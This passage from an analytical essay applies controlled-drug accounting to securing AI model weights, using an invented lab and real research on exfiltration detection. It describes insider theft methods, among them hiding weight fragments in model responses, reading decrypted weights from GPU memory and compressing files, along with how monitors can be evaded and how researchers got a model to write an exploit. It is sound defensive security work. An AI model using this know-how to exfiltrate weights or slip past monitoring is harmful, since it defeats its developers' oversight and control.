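If companies sell 100 units this year and the margin is 15%, next year's quota is 115 units, which limits sales only if they grow by more than 15%. The oxycodone quota grew by an average of 14.6% a year between 2002 and 2013. At that pace, a quota set at last year's sales plus 15% would have allowed the entire increase. Sales to pill mills also count as need, so if pill mills bought 10 of the 100 units, next year's quota would have room for them to buy 11.5.

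DEA's actual method weighs more evidence than this, but much of that evidence rises and falls with sales. Manufacturers request what they expect to sell, prescription data show what doctors prescribed, and FDA bases its usage projections partly on past use. None of these measures how much oxycodone patients should be taking. To hold demand down, a quota needs at least one input that does not rise with demand.

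DEA could have used one. Congressional auditors reported in 2003 that the agency gave Purdue Pharma, the maker of the oxycodone brand OxyContin, less than it requested after noticing steep sales growth. The regulations also let the head of DEA consider "any relevant factor", so he did not need a new law to refuse. The agency's defence is that it must not leave patients without medicine and that licensed doctors wrote the prescriptions. This defence has some force for any single year, when nobody could have said which kilograms were surplus, but much less for an eleven-year rise.

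Since 2018 the rules have listed diversion among the factors for setting quotas, and Congress has required DEA to estimate it for five opioids, including fentanyl and oxycodone. DEA looks for signs of diversion in prescription records, such as patients who visit several doctors or pay cash. Commenters objected that people change doctors or lose their insurance for innocent reasons. DEA answered, without giving a number, that few legitimate prescriptions would meet its criteria. The estimate probably also misses some diversion, because prescription records don't show whether a patient gave some of the pills to someone else.

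A national total has another weakness that better estimates would not fix. It limits manufacturers, and DEA states that the limit does not cap what any pharmacy may order. If DEA cut the total by a quarter, distributors would decide whether hospices or pill mills received less.

### A cap on copies

Larkfield's equivalent of a drug quota is a limit on the number of sites and stored copies. A drug quota limits the quantity in circulation, and therefore how much thieves can take. Because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, Larkfield's limit only reduces the number of places where he can get it.

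The oxycodone quota shows how such a cap could fail. Every request for another copy will come with a decent reason, such as faster service in Asia or a customer that insists on its own machines. If Larkfield raises the cap each time someone makes a good case, the cap will rise with demand instead of limiting it. Larkfield needs to base the cap on a number that the requesting team does not supply, and it can use the leak estimate.

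A third outside site, as risky as the other two, would raise the company's yearly chance of a leak from about 9.7% to about 13.3%. If Larkfield values exclusive possession of the weights at $500 million (another invented figure), that increase would add about $18 million a year in expected losses. A new data centre of its own would add about $4.5 million a year. The team that wants the copy then has to show that the site would earn more than the expected loss it adds, or give up one of the existing sites.

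The percentages are guesses, and a team that badly wants a copy will argue that its partner's risk is 1% rather than 4%. So the security team should set the figures before it sees any requests, and someone without a sales target should approve any changes.

Backups complicate the cap on copies. RAND recommends backing weights up regularly in secure locations, which guards against losing the model but gives thieves another place to steal it from. The machines that answer users' requests also load working copies into memory, and a busy service may run hundreds of them. Capping working copies would limit how many customers Larkfield can serve. It makes more sense to cap stored copies and sites, including backups, and to approve each group of machines that may load the weights from them.

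### Order forms and matching permits

Some features of DEA Form 222, the order form for Schedule II drugs, are relevant to model weights. A registrant can authorise particular employees to sign orders through a written power of attorney. Each person who signs electronically uses their own digital certificate rather than a shared password. The supplier may ship only to the registered address on the form, so a buyer cannot use a genuine registration to send drugs elsewhere.

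Shipments between countries need the approval of both governments. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the UN treaty of 1961, the process runs as follows:

1. The buyer obtains an import authorisation from its own government, naming the drug, the quantity and the supplier.
2. The supplier shows this to its government and applies for an export authorisation.
3. A copy of the export authorisation travels with the shipment, and the exporting government sends another to the importing one.
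4. When the drugs arrive, the importing government returns the authorisation with a note of the quantity that came in.

The treaty also bars exports that would take a country past its estimated needs for the year. A smuggler with a corrupt contact in one ministry still has to get past the other, and a shortfall in transit shows up in the paperwork. Both features help explain the very low diversion INCB reports for international trade in narcotic drugs.

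Inside the United States, the order form did much less to stop the pill mills, because it shows only that two registered parties agreed to a sale. A Florida clinic could order oxycodone on a correctly completed Form 222. Many hydrocodone pills did not need the form at all, because the common combination tablets stayed in Schedule III until October 2014 and distributors could sell them on an ordinary invoice.

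### Moving a copy of the weights

Unlike a shipment of tablets, a transfer of weights leaves the sender with everything it had before. Approving a transfer therefore means approving a new copy, which should count against the cap unless the receiver is replacing a copy it already has. This links the order form to the quota more closely than DEA does, since a pharmacy's order does not affect the national total.

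Suppose Larkfield wants to send an updated model to its cloud provider. An adapted order form could work like this:

1. A named person at the cloud provider requests the update, stating the model version, the site, the purpose and a date after which the request expires.
2. A named person at Larkfield checks the request against the approval list and the cap, and signs it.
3. Larkfield's system encrypts the file and records its hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file.
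4. The cloud provider receives the file, computes the hash itself and confirms that the two match.
5. Larkfield releases the decryption key to the approved machines only, and the provider deletes the old version and signs a statement that it has done so.

RAND recommends several of these measures, including encryption in storage and in transit, hashes and digital signatures, and limiting network access for transfers to authorised users. The two-sided approval comes from the drug system. With it, an employee of the cloud provider who wanted an extra copy would need an accomplice at Larkfield or would have to bypass the procedure.

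A thief's obvious move is to skip the form, so the form won't help catch one unless Larkfield also measures the data leaving its network and finds a movement that nobody approved. Step five is also weak, because the provider could keep the old version and sign anyway. The procedure is good at preventing careless copying by honest staff, such as an engineer who puts the weights on a test server to save time.

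### Government control over weights

A government may also decide who gets Larkfield's model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad or to transfer them within another country.

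Parts of the *AI Diffusion Rule* resembled drug control. In it, BIS warned cloud companies that weights could easily leave for a forbidden destination "due to their digital nature". A company that helped certain foreign-owned customers train a covered model was to ask whether they planned to export it, which is a little like a distributor's duty to question a suspicious order. Firms that applied for approval of a data centre faced requirements on ownership, staff and supply chains. If they could not vouch for everything themselves, they had to identify the other companies involved in running the site, information that would have been useful to Fireworks' customers.

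None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it, saying the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, found that Commerce had not completed the steps needed to rescind the rule, which remained legally in effect but unenforced.

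### The order that took Fable 5 offline

A month after that decision, Commerce restricted a model by letter. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

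The directive did not require a complete shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because the directive took effect at once and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". On 26 June the government let a selected group regain access to Mythos 5. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day.

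The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. If Anthropic's tests are right, the incident was a poor reason to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people. It is still an open question whether a government should be able to act that fast. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

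The directive's legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

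An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that Commerce probably could not have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, because the category for weights was to come from the January 2025 rule that the administration had dropped. GAO considers the rule still on the books, but Commerce would have trouble relying on a category that it has told its own staff to ignore.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes the exemption of 26 June as covering "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own. In effect, the government had begun to keep a register of approved users for a single model, without published criteria for getting on it.

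Controls on moving the weights and controls on using the model require different preparations. The January 2025 rule covered movements of weights. Larkfield makes only a handful of these a year, and a company with an approval list could apply for licences without much trouble. The June 2026 letter covered every user of a public service, and no developer can vet millions of people in an afternoon. Larkfield can still prepare for the part that affects its custodians. If its list records each named person's citizenship, where employment law allows, an order against foreign nationals need not stop the engineers who keep the weights secure.

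### Larkfield's approval list

Larkfield draws up a list of four sites, with one stored copy at each, and 31 people who may read or move the file. Nobody else may, including the chief executive.

| Site | Custodian | Approved activity | Stored copies | Named people | Who checks the people | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | Larkfield | Research and internal use | 1 | 12 | Larkfield | After 12 months |
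| Data centre 2 | Larkfield | Public service | 1 | 8 | Larkfield | After 12 months |
| Cloud region | Cloud provider | Part of the public service | 1 | 6 | Provider, with records open to Larkfield | After 6 months, or on a change of owner or host |
| Government machine room | Government customer | The customer's own use | 1 | 5 | The customer alone | After 6 months, or when the contract ends |

Ten hours of checks on each of the 31 people would take 310 hours, about two months' work for one employee. DEA could never do that much checking for its registrants. The last row is the weakest because Larkfield has to trust checks that it cannot see. The shorter term gives Larkfield a regular occasion to ask whether the customer still needs the file.

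Two disputes arise in the list's first month. A software company wants its own copy so that it can offer the model to hospitals. The sales team expects the deal to bring in $6 million a year, but a third outside site would cost $18 million in expected losses, so Larkfield offers the company access through its public service instead. The cloud provider then asks to move its copy to a cheaper building that belongs to another firm. The provider considers this a change of address, but Larkfield treats the building as a new site with a new host, which the old approval does not cover.

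## Counting stock and copies

Larkfield's approval list allows one stored copy at each of four sites, and somebody now has to check that each site holds exactly one. Pharmacies do a similar check on their tablets, called reconciliation.

### The two-yearly count

The eCFR's *Inventory requirements* sets a low legal minimum. A registrant must count its controlled drugs on the day it starts business and then at least once every two years. The count covers everything the registrant has or controls, including damaged tablets awaiting disposal and stock that a warehouse keeps on its behalf. Each registered location must do its own count.

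The rule also lets pharmacy staff estimate the contents of an open bottle of a Schedule III, IV or V drug unless the bottle holds more than 1,000 tablets, though they must count every tablet of a Schedule II drug such as oxycodone. An employee can therefore take twenty alprazolam tablets from an open bottle of 500 with little risk that the inventory will expose the theft. In its notice *Board of Dental Examiners Inventory of Controlled Substances*, the New Hampshire Board of Dental Examiners reports that state inspectors commonly find practitioners' two-yearly inventories out of date or missing.

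### From a count to a missing total

Reconciliation turns a count into a number of missing tablets. Suppose a pharmacy starts with 10,000 tablets, receives 4,000, dispenses 3,600, and returns or destroys 100. Its expected stock is then:

10,000 + 4,000 − 3,600 − 100 = 10,300

If there should be 10,300 tablets in stock and staff count 10,240, then 60 are missing. The shortfall doesn't show when they went missing or who might be responsible. If the last count was two years ago, they could have gone missing at any time since.

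A running inventory narrows down when a loss occurred. Staff write a new balance after every delivery and every prescription, so they can check the shelf against the record on any day. The eCFR's *General requirements for continuing records* expressly exempts registrants from keeping one, though many do. GAO's *VA Controls Over Addictive Drugs* (1991) describes a case at the veterans' hospital in San Francisco, where a pharmacist filling a prescription for Percocet, an oxycodone painkiller, noticed that the record showed more tablets than the shelf held. An employee had taken 45. Because the theft was recent, security staff could question the people who had been nearby, and they recovered the tablets.

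Many pharmacies also count blind, meaning the person counting doesn't know the expected figure. Someone who knows the count should be 10,300 may stop at a plausible number or, after a long shift, write down 10,300 without opening the bottles.

When a count doesn't match the records, staff recount and look for an innocent cause, such as an unrecorded delivery or a bottle on the wrong shelf. The veterans' hospitals in GAO's report had to tell the director about any discrepancy in their counts of the strongest drugs that they could not readily resolve.

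Managers can also miss a theft by dismissing small gaps. If the pharmacy ignores any gap below 1% of expected stock, here 103 tablets, it will overlook the missing 60. If it then adopts 10,240 as its new opening stock, the books will no longer show the gap. At 100 tablets a month, a thief could take 2,400 in two years without any monthly gap reaching the limit. Adding up the gaps from one count to the next would expose him, because honest mistakes tend to produce both surpluses and shortages, while theft produces only shortages.

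### Books that balance because somebody changed them

A thief who can edit the records can make them match the count. To hide the 60 missing tablets, she can record 3,660 dispensed instead of 3,600, or 3,940 received instead of 4,000. Either entry lowers the expected stock to 10,240, the number counted.

Two technicians at a Chicago pharmacy did this on a much larger scale. DEA's *Chicago pharmacy technician sentenced to five years in prison for stealing opioids* (2019) puts the theft at about 56,108 hydrocodone pills between October 2015 and December 2017, or more than 2,100 a month. According to CBS News' *Chicago Pharmacy Techs Stole 56,000 Vicodin Pills*, prosecutors alleged that the pair falsified inventory forms to make it look as if the pills had never arrived or had gone to patients. The thefts lasted 26 months, so at least one of the counts required every two years must have come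 due during that time.

Both kinds of false entry contradict evidence that the technicians did not control. The distributor had its own record of what it shipped, and an investigator could have asked the supposed patients what they received, but someone has to make those comparisons. The Justice Department later announced a settlement with the pharmacy after a DEA audit found that the pharmacy's records of what it had received and where the drugs had gone were inadequate.

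Another technician kept the stolen tablets out of her pharmacy's records. Pharmacy Times describes how she ordered six bottles of 500 hydrocodone tablets at a time, in a brand the pharmacy did not stock, and timed the deliveries for her own shifts. She hid the bottles in a storeroom, destroyed the packing invoice and carried them to her car while the pharmacist was on a break. The pharmacy had no recorded receipts of that brand and expected none on the shelf, so the expected and actual counts were both zero. She took an estimated total of over 216,000 tablets, or 72 such orders. She was caught because the pharmacist found a bottle she had not yet moved.

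Hospital wards are also vulnerable because nurses record the final use of a drug themselves. The VA Office of Inspector General's *December 2024 Highlights* (2025) reports that an intensive care nurse at a veterans' hospital in Connecticut stole drugs about three times a week for six months in 2023. She recorded that she had given them to patients or properly disposed of what was left over. Her patients were seriously ill and would have made poor witnesses, so catching this kind of theft depends more on monitoring staff behavior than on counting stock.

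### Fifty years of checks at veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals for veterans, and outside reviewers have examined its drug controls repeatedly since 1975. GAO's *Reassessment Of Veterans Administration's Controls Over Drugs* (1980) found that five years of efforts had largely failed to correct the weaknesses first identified.

The 1991 review is the most instructive because the hospitals ran two systems at once. For Schedule II drugs and Schedule III narcotics, people from outside the pharmacy made unannounced monthly inspections and compared a physical count with the records. For the weaker controlled drugs, VA required records and a yearly count, twice as often as the law requires, but neither VA nor the law required anyone to compare the two. Only 12 of 225 pharmacies made that comparison every month for all the weaker drugs,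 and 120 did no more than VA's minimum.

At the hospital in Togus, Maine, three pharmacy employees stole nearly 3 million tablets of diazepam, the tranquilliser sold as Valium, over ten years, or about a dozen 500-tablet bottles a week. The managers knew nothing until the FBI, which was investigating street sales, contacted them. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, an employee admitted to more than three years of theft, but the pharmacy's records were too poor for prosecutors to establish how much she had taken. In Huntington, West Virginia, at least 19,000 diazepam tablets disappeared in nine months. At least 28 pharmacy employees had access to them, and nobody was arrested.

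GAO deliberately visited some hospitals with large losses, so these cases don't show what was typical. Some thefts of the stronger drugs may also have gone undiscovered despite the monthly inspections. Even so, the contrast between 45 tablets in San Francisco and 3 million in Togus is hard to explain without the difference in checking. Comparing diazepam purchases with prescriptions each year should have revealed a gap of 300,000 tablets.

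VA responded by tightening its rules. GAO's *VA Health Care* (1992) reported much better control of bulk supplies and a plan for running-inventory software by that December, but found that the areas where staff dispensed drugs were lagging.

Later reviews found that VA had the right procedures but that staff often skipped them. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Controlled Substances Inspection Program at Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2014) covered 58 hospitals and other facilities. Inspectors had missed at least one monthly inspection in six months in 109 (20%) of 544 areas that held controlled drugs outside the pharmacy. They were also supposed to pick a day and compare what the pharmacy had sent to each drug cabinet with what had arrived, but they skipped this check in 24% of inspections.

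Three years later, GAO's *VA Health Care* (2017) examined four hospitals. One had missed 131 of 308 required inspections (43%), another had missed 118 of 702 (17%), and the other two had missed none. At the worst hospital, nobody had inspected the operating room in 14 months, because inspectors had to come outside its normal hours and their work schedules did not allow it. Nobody had inspected the bronchoscopy laboratory either, because the coordinator did not know that it held controlled drugs.

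Some of the inspections that took place failed to verify the stock properly. At one hospital, inspectors checking the emergency store counted the shipping boxes without opening them. At another, inspectors compared their count with a figure a hospital official had written down rather than with the pharmacy's inventory report.

The inspectors had other full-time jobs and often left inspections until the end of the month, then fell ill or ran out of time. Both hospitals that missed nothing had a second coordinator who could step in. The figures from the 2014 and 2017 reviews can't be extended to all veterans' hospitals, and GAO could not exclude inspections missed for acceptable reasons. But both reviews found the same failure as an earlier one in 2009, so it was evidently not confined to a few bad sites.

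The most recent review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), examined drug cabinets that let staff take out medicine without naming a patient. In some of them, a nurse can type "Floor Stock" instead of a name. The review estimated that, for one cabinet brand in fiscal 2024, hospitals could not fully account for 10,900 (46%) of 23,500 such removals of high-risk drugs that are not controlled substances. The anaesthetic propofol was the hardest to trace. Only one of 40 controlled-drug removals was untraceable, but that sample is too small to estimate a rate. Of 137 sets of local rules, 121 included no process for monitoring removals made without a patient's name.

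None of this establishes a rate of unexplained losses. One of the few published figures comes from CBS News, which reported at least five incidents of lost or unaccounted-for controlled drugs in a year at the veterans' hospital in Washington. The hospital had missed more than 40% of its inspections, so the true number may well have been higher.

### The missing entry

If a lab counts copies of its weights the way a pharmacy counts drugs, the totals still balance after a theft because the original stays where it was. The file hashes also still match because reading a file does not change it.

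A thief in a pharmacy usually has to falsify an entry or leave a discrepancy. An engineer who steals the weights only has to leave his copy out of the records, because they rely on people reporting the copies they make. His theft is most like that of the hydrocodone technician, whose tablets were never entered in the books. The pharmacist caught her only because a bottle was still on the premises. A stolen copy of the weights may already have left, so Larkfield also needs to count things that a thief would have to use to get a working copy.

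### What can be counted

Larkfield can start by searching every disk it controls for files with the same hash as the weights. This would find a copy that a careless engineer had left on a test server, but a thief can defeat the search by changing a single number in his copy, which changes the hash. Larkfield could instead look for very large files that nobody can explain, but a data centre holds many large files of training data, and a thief can cut his copy into small pieces.

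Decryption keys are more useful. A decryption key is a short secret that turns an encrypted file back into a usable one. If every stored copy is encrypted and the keys sit on a separate key server, each machine has to request a key before it can load the weights, and the server can log the request. Larkfield can then make a real comparison:

keys released = approved machine start-ups

A thief who has only the encrypted file cannot run the model. If he requests a key from the server, the log will show a release that matches no approved start-up. He can avoid this by stealing a key from a machine that already has one, and a key is even easier to copy than the weights. This is why RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, which can keep the key inside a chip where software cannot read it.

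The log also has to show who made each request. If twelve engineers start machines through one shared account, Larkfield will know that someone loaded the weights but not who. Similarly, a hospital that records "Floor Stock" knows that a dose left the cabinet but not which patient it was for.

Larkfield can count the machines themselves through confidential computing, hardware features that isolate a running program from everything else on the computer, including the cloud provider's control software. Before the key server releases a key, the machine sends a signed report from its chip that identifies its hardware and software. The server releases keys only to machines on Larkfield's list. An employee of the cloud provider could then no longer load the weights on a spare machine just by copying the encrypted file there.

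This protection has gaps while the model is running. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that confidential computing controls who may read a graphics chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because the chip needs them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who can physically probe the chip may still be able to read them. The protection also has to cover every connected component and adds roughly 10% to 20% to response times, so most models run without it.

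*CloakLM*, by Jain and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt a neural network exactly by monitoring the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics chip. In another, attackers extracted data from the chip's memory while the model kept answering users. Neither theft would change the number of files, keys or machines. The paper's own method scatters the weights around the chip's memory so that stolen data is hard to reassemble. The paper presents this as a way to make theft harder, not as a guarantee of secrecy.

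Backups on removable drives are the only form of the weights that can be counted like bottles of tablets. If someone takes a drive from a vault, a monthly count will show that it is missing. Automatic backups are harder to track because the software may copy a whole disk every night without anyone deciding to copy the weights.

Larkfield should also count the copies it destroys. Pharmacies record destroyed stock with the signatures of two witnesses, but witnesses to a deletion cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Destroying the encryption key does more because it disables every copy still encrypted with that key, including any Larkfield has forgotten, but not copies already decrypted. If Larkfield gives each site its own key for each version of the model, it can retire one site's old copies without interrupting the others.

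### The European register

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* already calls for a list of this kind. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where it stores a covered model's unreleased weights.

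The duty applies only to companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, and the drafters assumed that this would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company may replace the register with another measure that tracks all copies equally well, if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office.

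The Code requires companies to review at least every six months who has access to the weights, but it sets no interval for checking the register against the actual devices. The register covers only stored weights. The Code deals separately with weights in use, which should be decrypted only into memory that is wiped when the power goes off. A company's register could therefore meet the Code's requirements and still omit the hundreds of machines running its model.

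A register lists only known places, so the hospital's uninspected laboratory would have been missing from it too. Another measure in the Code comes closer to detecting theft by requiring an alert when anyone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage.

### Larkfield's register

Larkfield adds the machines and the keys to its register and does its first monthly count. The person who searches the storage does not see the expected figures. Both the company and the results are invented.

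| Site | Stored copies expected | Stored copies found | Machines approved to decrypt | Approved start-ups | Keys released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Data centre 2 | 1 | 2 | 120 | 310 | 310 |
| Cloud region | 1 | 1 | 60 | 150 | 153 |
| Government machine room | 1 | 1, by the customer's account | 4 | 4, by the customer's account | 4, by the customer's account |

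The extra copy at data centre 2 comes from backup software that nobody configured to skip the disk with the weights. The software has been running for five months. Larkfield deletes the backup and adds the backup system to its list of places to search.

The cloud region released three more keys than it should have. Two went to machines that crashed while loading the model and requested a key again, but nobody can explain the third. Larkfield takes the machine that received it out of service to examine it and replaces the site's key, although a new key won't help if somebody has already decrypted the weights.

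The government customer's machines have no connection to Larkfield, so the customer runs its own key server and sends the figures in a monthly letter. An insider there who copied the weights and the key could hide the copy by falsifying the letter, or simply by not mentioning it, without having to falsify Larkfield's register.

This register would probably expose a forgotten copy on a test server, a missing backup drive, or an employee who tried to start the model on an unapproved machine. It would not reveal the theft of the encrypted file alone, which matters less because the thief could not use it. An intruder who controlled the key server could delete his own request from the log, much as the Chicago technicians changed their inventory. To make that harder, Larkfield immediately sends each entry to a second log run by a different team, so the intruder would have to alter both.

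The register would not show the most damaging theft. An administrator at the cloud provider could read the decrypted weights from the memory of an approved machine without changing any figure in the table. Larkfield's best chance of noticing would be to detect the terabyte of data leaving the building.

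## Accounting for the data that leaves

A thief who copies Larkfield's weights still has to get the copy to a machine he controls. Unless he carries out a drive, the copy has to cross the company's network, and Larkfield can measure what crosses it:

data that left − data that approved uses explain = unexplained data

Approved outgoing traffic includes responses to users, authorized transfers of the weights, and routine data such as software logs. A stolen copy adds to the total outgoing traffic, so comparing that total with the approved traffic can expose a theft that a count of files would miss.

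This accounting has one large gap. Larkfield sends 1 TB of responses a day, which is also the size of the weights. A thief who controlled the servers could send pieces of the weights in place of responses and finish in a day, and the total would look normal. Larkfield therefore has to limit the traffic it can and check the contents of the rest.

### Limits on uploads

Security engineers call data leaving a protected network "egress". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. These controls cap the speed at which data can leave, so the large size of the weights helps the defender. The company can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had already broken into much of its network would struggle to finish before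 somebody noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to work out which data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic still listed the limits first among ten notable security controls in its risk report of February 2026. It designed the controls to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. All 31 people on Larkfield's list would fit that description. Anthropic also serves its main models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a limit has to hold everywhere the weights are stored.

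Larkfield sets a limit for each site. Data centre 1 does research and has no outside users, so 10 GB a day is enough, and at that rate the file would take 100 days to leave. Data centre 2 sends out 700 GB of responses a day, so its limit has to be higher, say 800 GB, which would let the file leave in 30 hours. The cloud region sends the other 300 GB and gets a limit of 400 GB. Upload limits protect the research site well but do very little for the two sites that serve the public.

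### Re-running a sample of the responses

For those two sites, Larkfield needs to know whether its model really produced the responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume a thief has taken over a server that answers users. The thief hides pieces of the weights in normal-looking responses, and an accomplice with a customer account collects them.

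The check relies on a language model's output being largely reproducible. To produce each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software makes a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence, so running the same model on the same prompt with the same seed reproduces nearly every token. In the experiments, tiny rounding differences between runs left only about 2% of tokens with more than one plausible value. A thief can send a message only by choosing between plausible values, so he has very few tokens to use.

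The procedure has four steps:

1. The server that passes messages between users and the model logs every request and response, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample from the log and re-runs it with its own copy of the model and the same seeds.
3. For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to produce it, allowing for rounding differences.
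4. The security team investigates responses that contain too many unlikely tokens.

Checking a response takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the finished text and can process all of it at once, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as a model can write it. The server also doesn't need to check every response. If 1% of responses carried stolen data, a random sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99% probability, whether Larkfield had sent a million responses or a billion.

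Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models: two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with responses of up to 500 tokens. At each position, they counted the tokens the check would have allowed and treated the choice among them as information a thief could send.

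On the 30-billion-weight model, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the text's theoretical capacity for information, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB file through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the thief knows exactly what the check will accept. But the largest model tested is small compared with a frontier model, and the tests covered only text. They also left out a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to approve, which could let a thief hide more data.

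The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate of fewer than 10⁻² of honest tokens, or one in 100, but the body gives 10⁻² *per cent*, or one in 10,000. The body is almost certainly right, since the paper's charts also show the rate in per cent, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) read the figure as one in 10,000 in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

### What has to be trustworthy

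The 200-fold figure depends on several assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues set out:

- The verification server runs the correct code. It can work slowly, so Larkfield can cut it off from almost everything else.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it. Otherwise a thief could send one response and log another, much as the Chicago pharmacy technicians recorded tablets for patients who never received them.
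- The thief can't predict or influence which responses the server will check. The inspectors at veterans' hospitals who left their visits until the end of the month would fail this test.
- The verification server isn't itself a way out. It holds the weights, so Larkfield adds it to the list of approved machines and lets it send out nothing except its verdicts.
- The seeds come from a trusted source. Some services let customers choose a seed so that they can repeat a result, and Larkfield would have to withdraw that option.

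The threat model also excludes thieves who physically take the hardware or send information by some means other than the responses. The assumptions are reasonable if an intruder controls one of the machines that answer users. If he has administrator rights over the whole data centre, including the log, Larkfield learns very little from the check. A different team should therefore run the log and the verification server.

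Re-running responses also means the company processes customers' conversations a second time. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, so that staff look at a customer's identity only when the count passes a set level.

### From a flagged token to an alarm

If one token in 10,000 is falsely flagged, a 500-token response has about a 5% chance of containing at least one false flag, so a security team that investigated every flag would spend its time on legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues left it to each developer to decide how many flags should set off an alarm.

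*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that a single dangerous token triggers. On four models of 3 to 32 billion weights, the alarm went off for nearly every stream of 250 honest responses and missed every attack by a simulated thief who did not know the seeds. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

Their replacement adds up evidence across responses, and it works like a gambler who starts with one dollar. Before each response, he can bet that it will differ from the expected text more than honest responses usually do. He wins money if it does and loses some if it doesn't, and the alarm sounds if he reaches 200 dollars. If all the traffic is honest, the bets are no better than fair, so his chance of ever reaching 200 dollars is at most 1 in 200. The researchers first measure how much honest responses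 vary, and they allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that they measured it badly. The chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This version caught every simulated theft by a thief without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. A thief who could work out the seeds had to leak more slowly, but on some models the monitor did not catch him within 250 responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such leaks may be too slow to carry a whole set of weights but could still carry a small secret.

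The 1% guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts and the software have not changed since the researchers measured honest traffic. Larkfield would have to measure again after every major software update, and perhaps whenever a large new customer changed the mix.

### A smaller file

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief moves the full terabyte. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that he may be able to compress the weights first. A thief can compress them further than a company would, because he doesn't need to run the compressed file efficiently and can accept one that takes a lot of work to restore. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the researchers reduced the file about 16-fold and lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. They think 100-fold compression is possible for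 some models.

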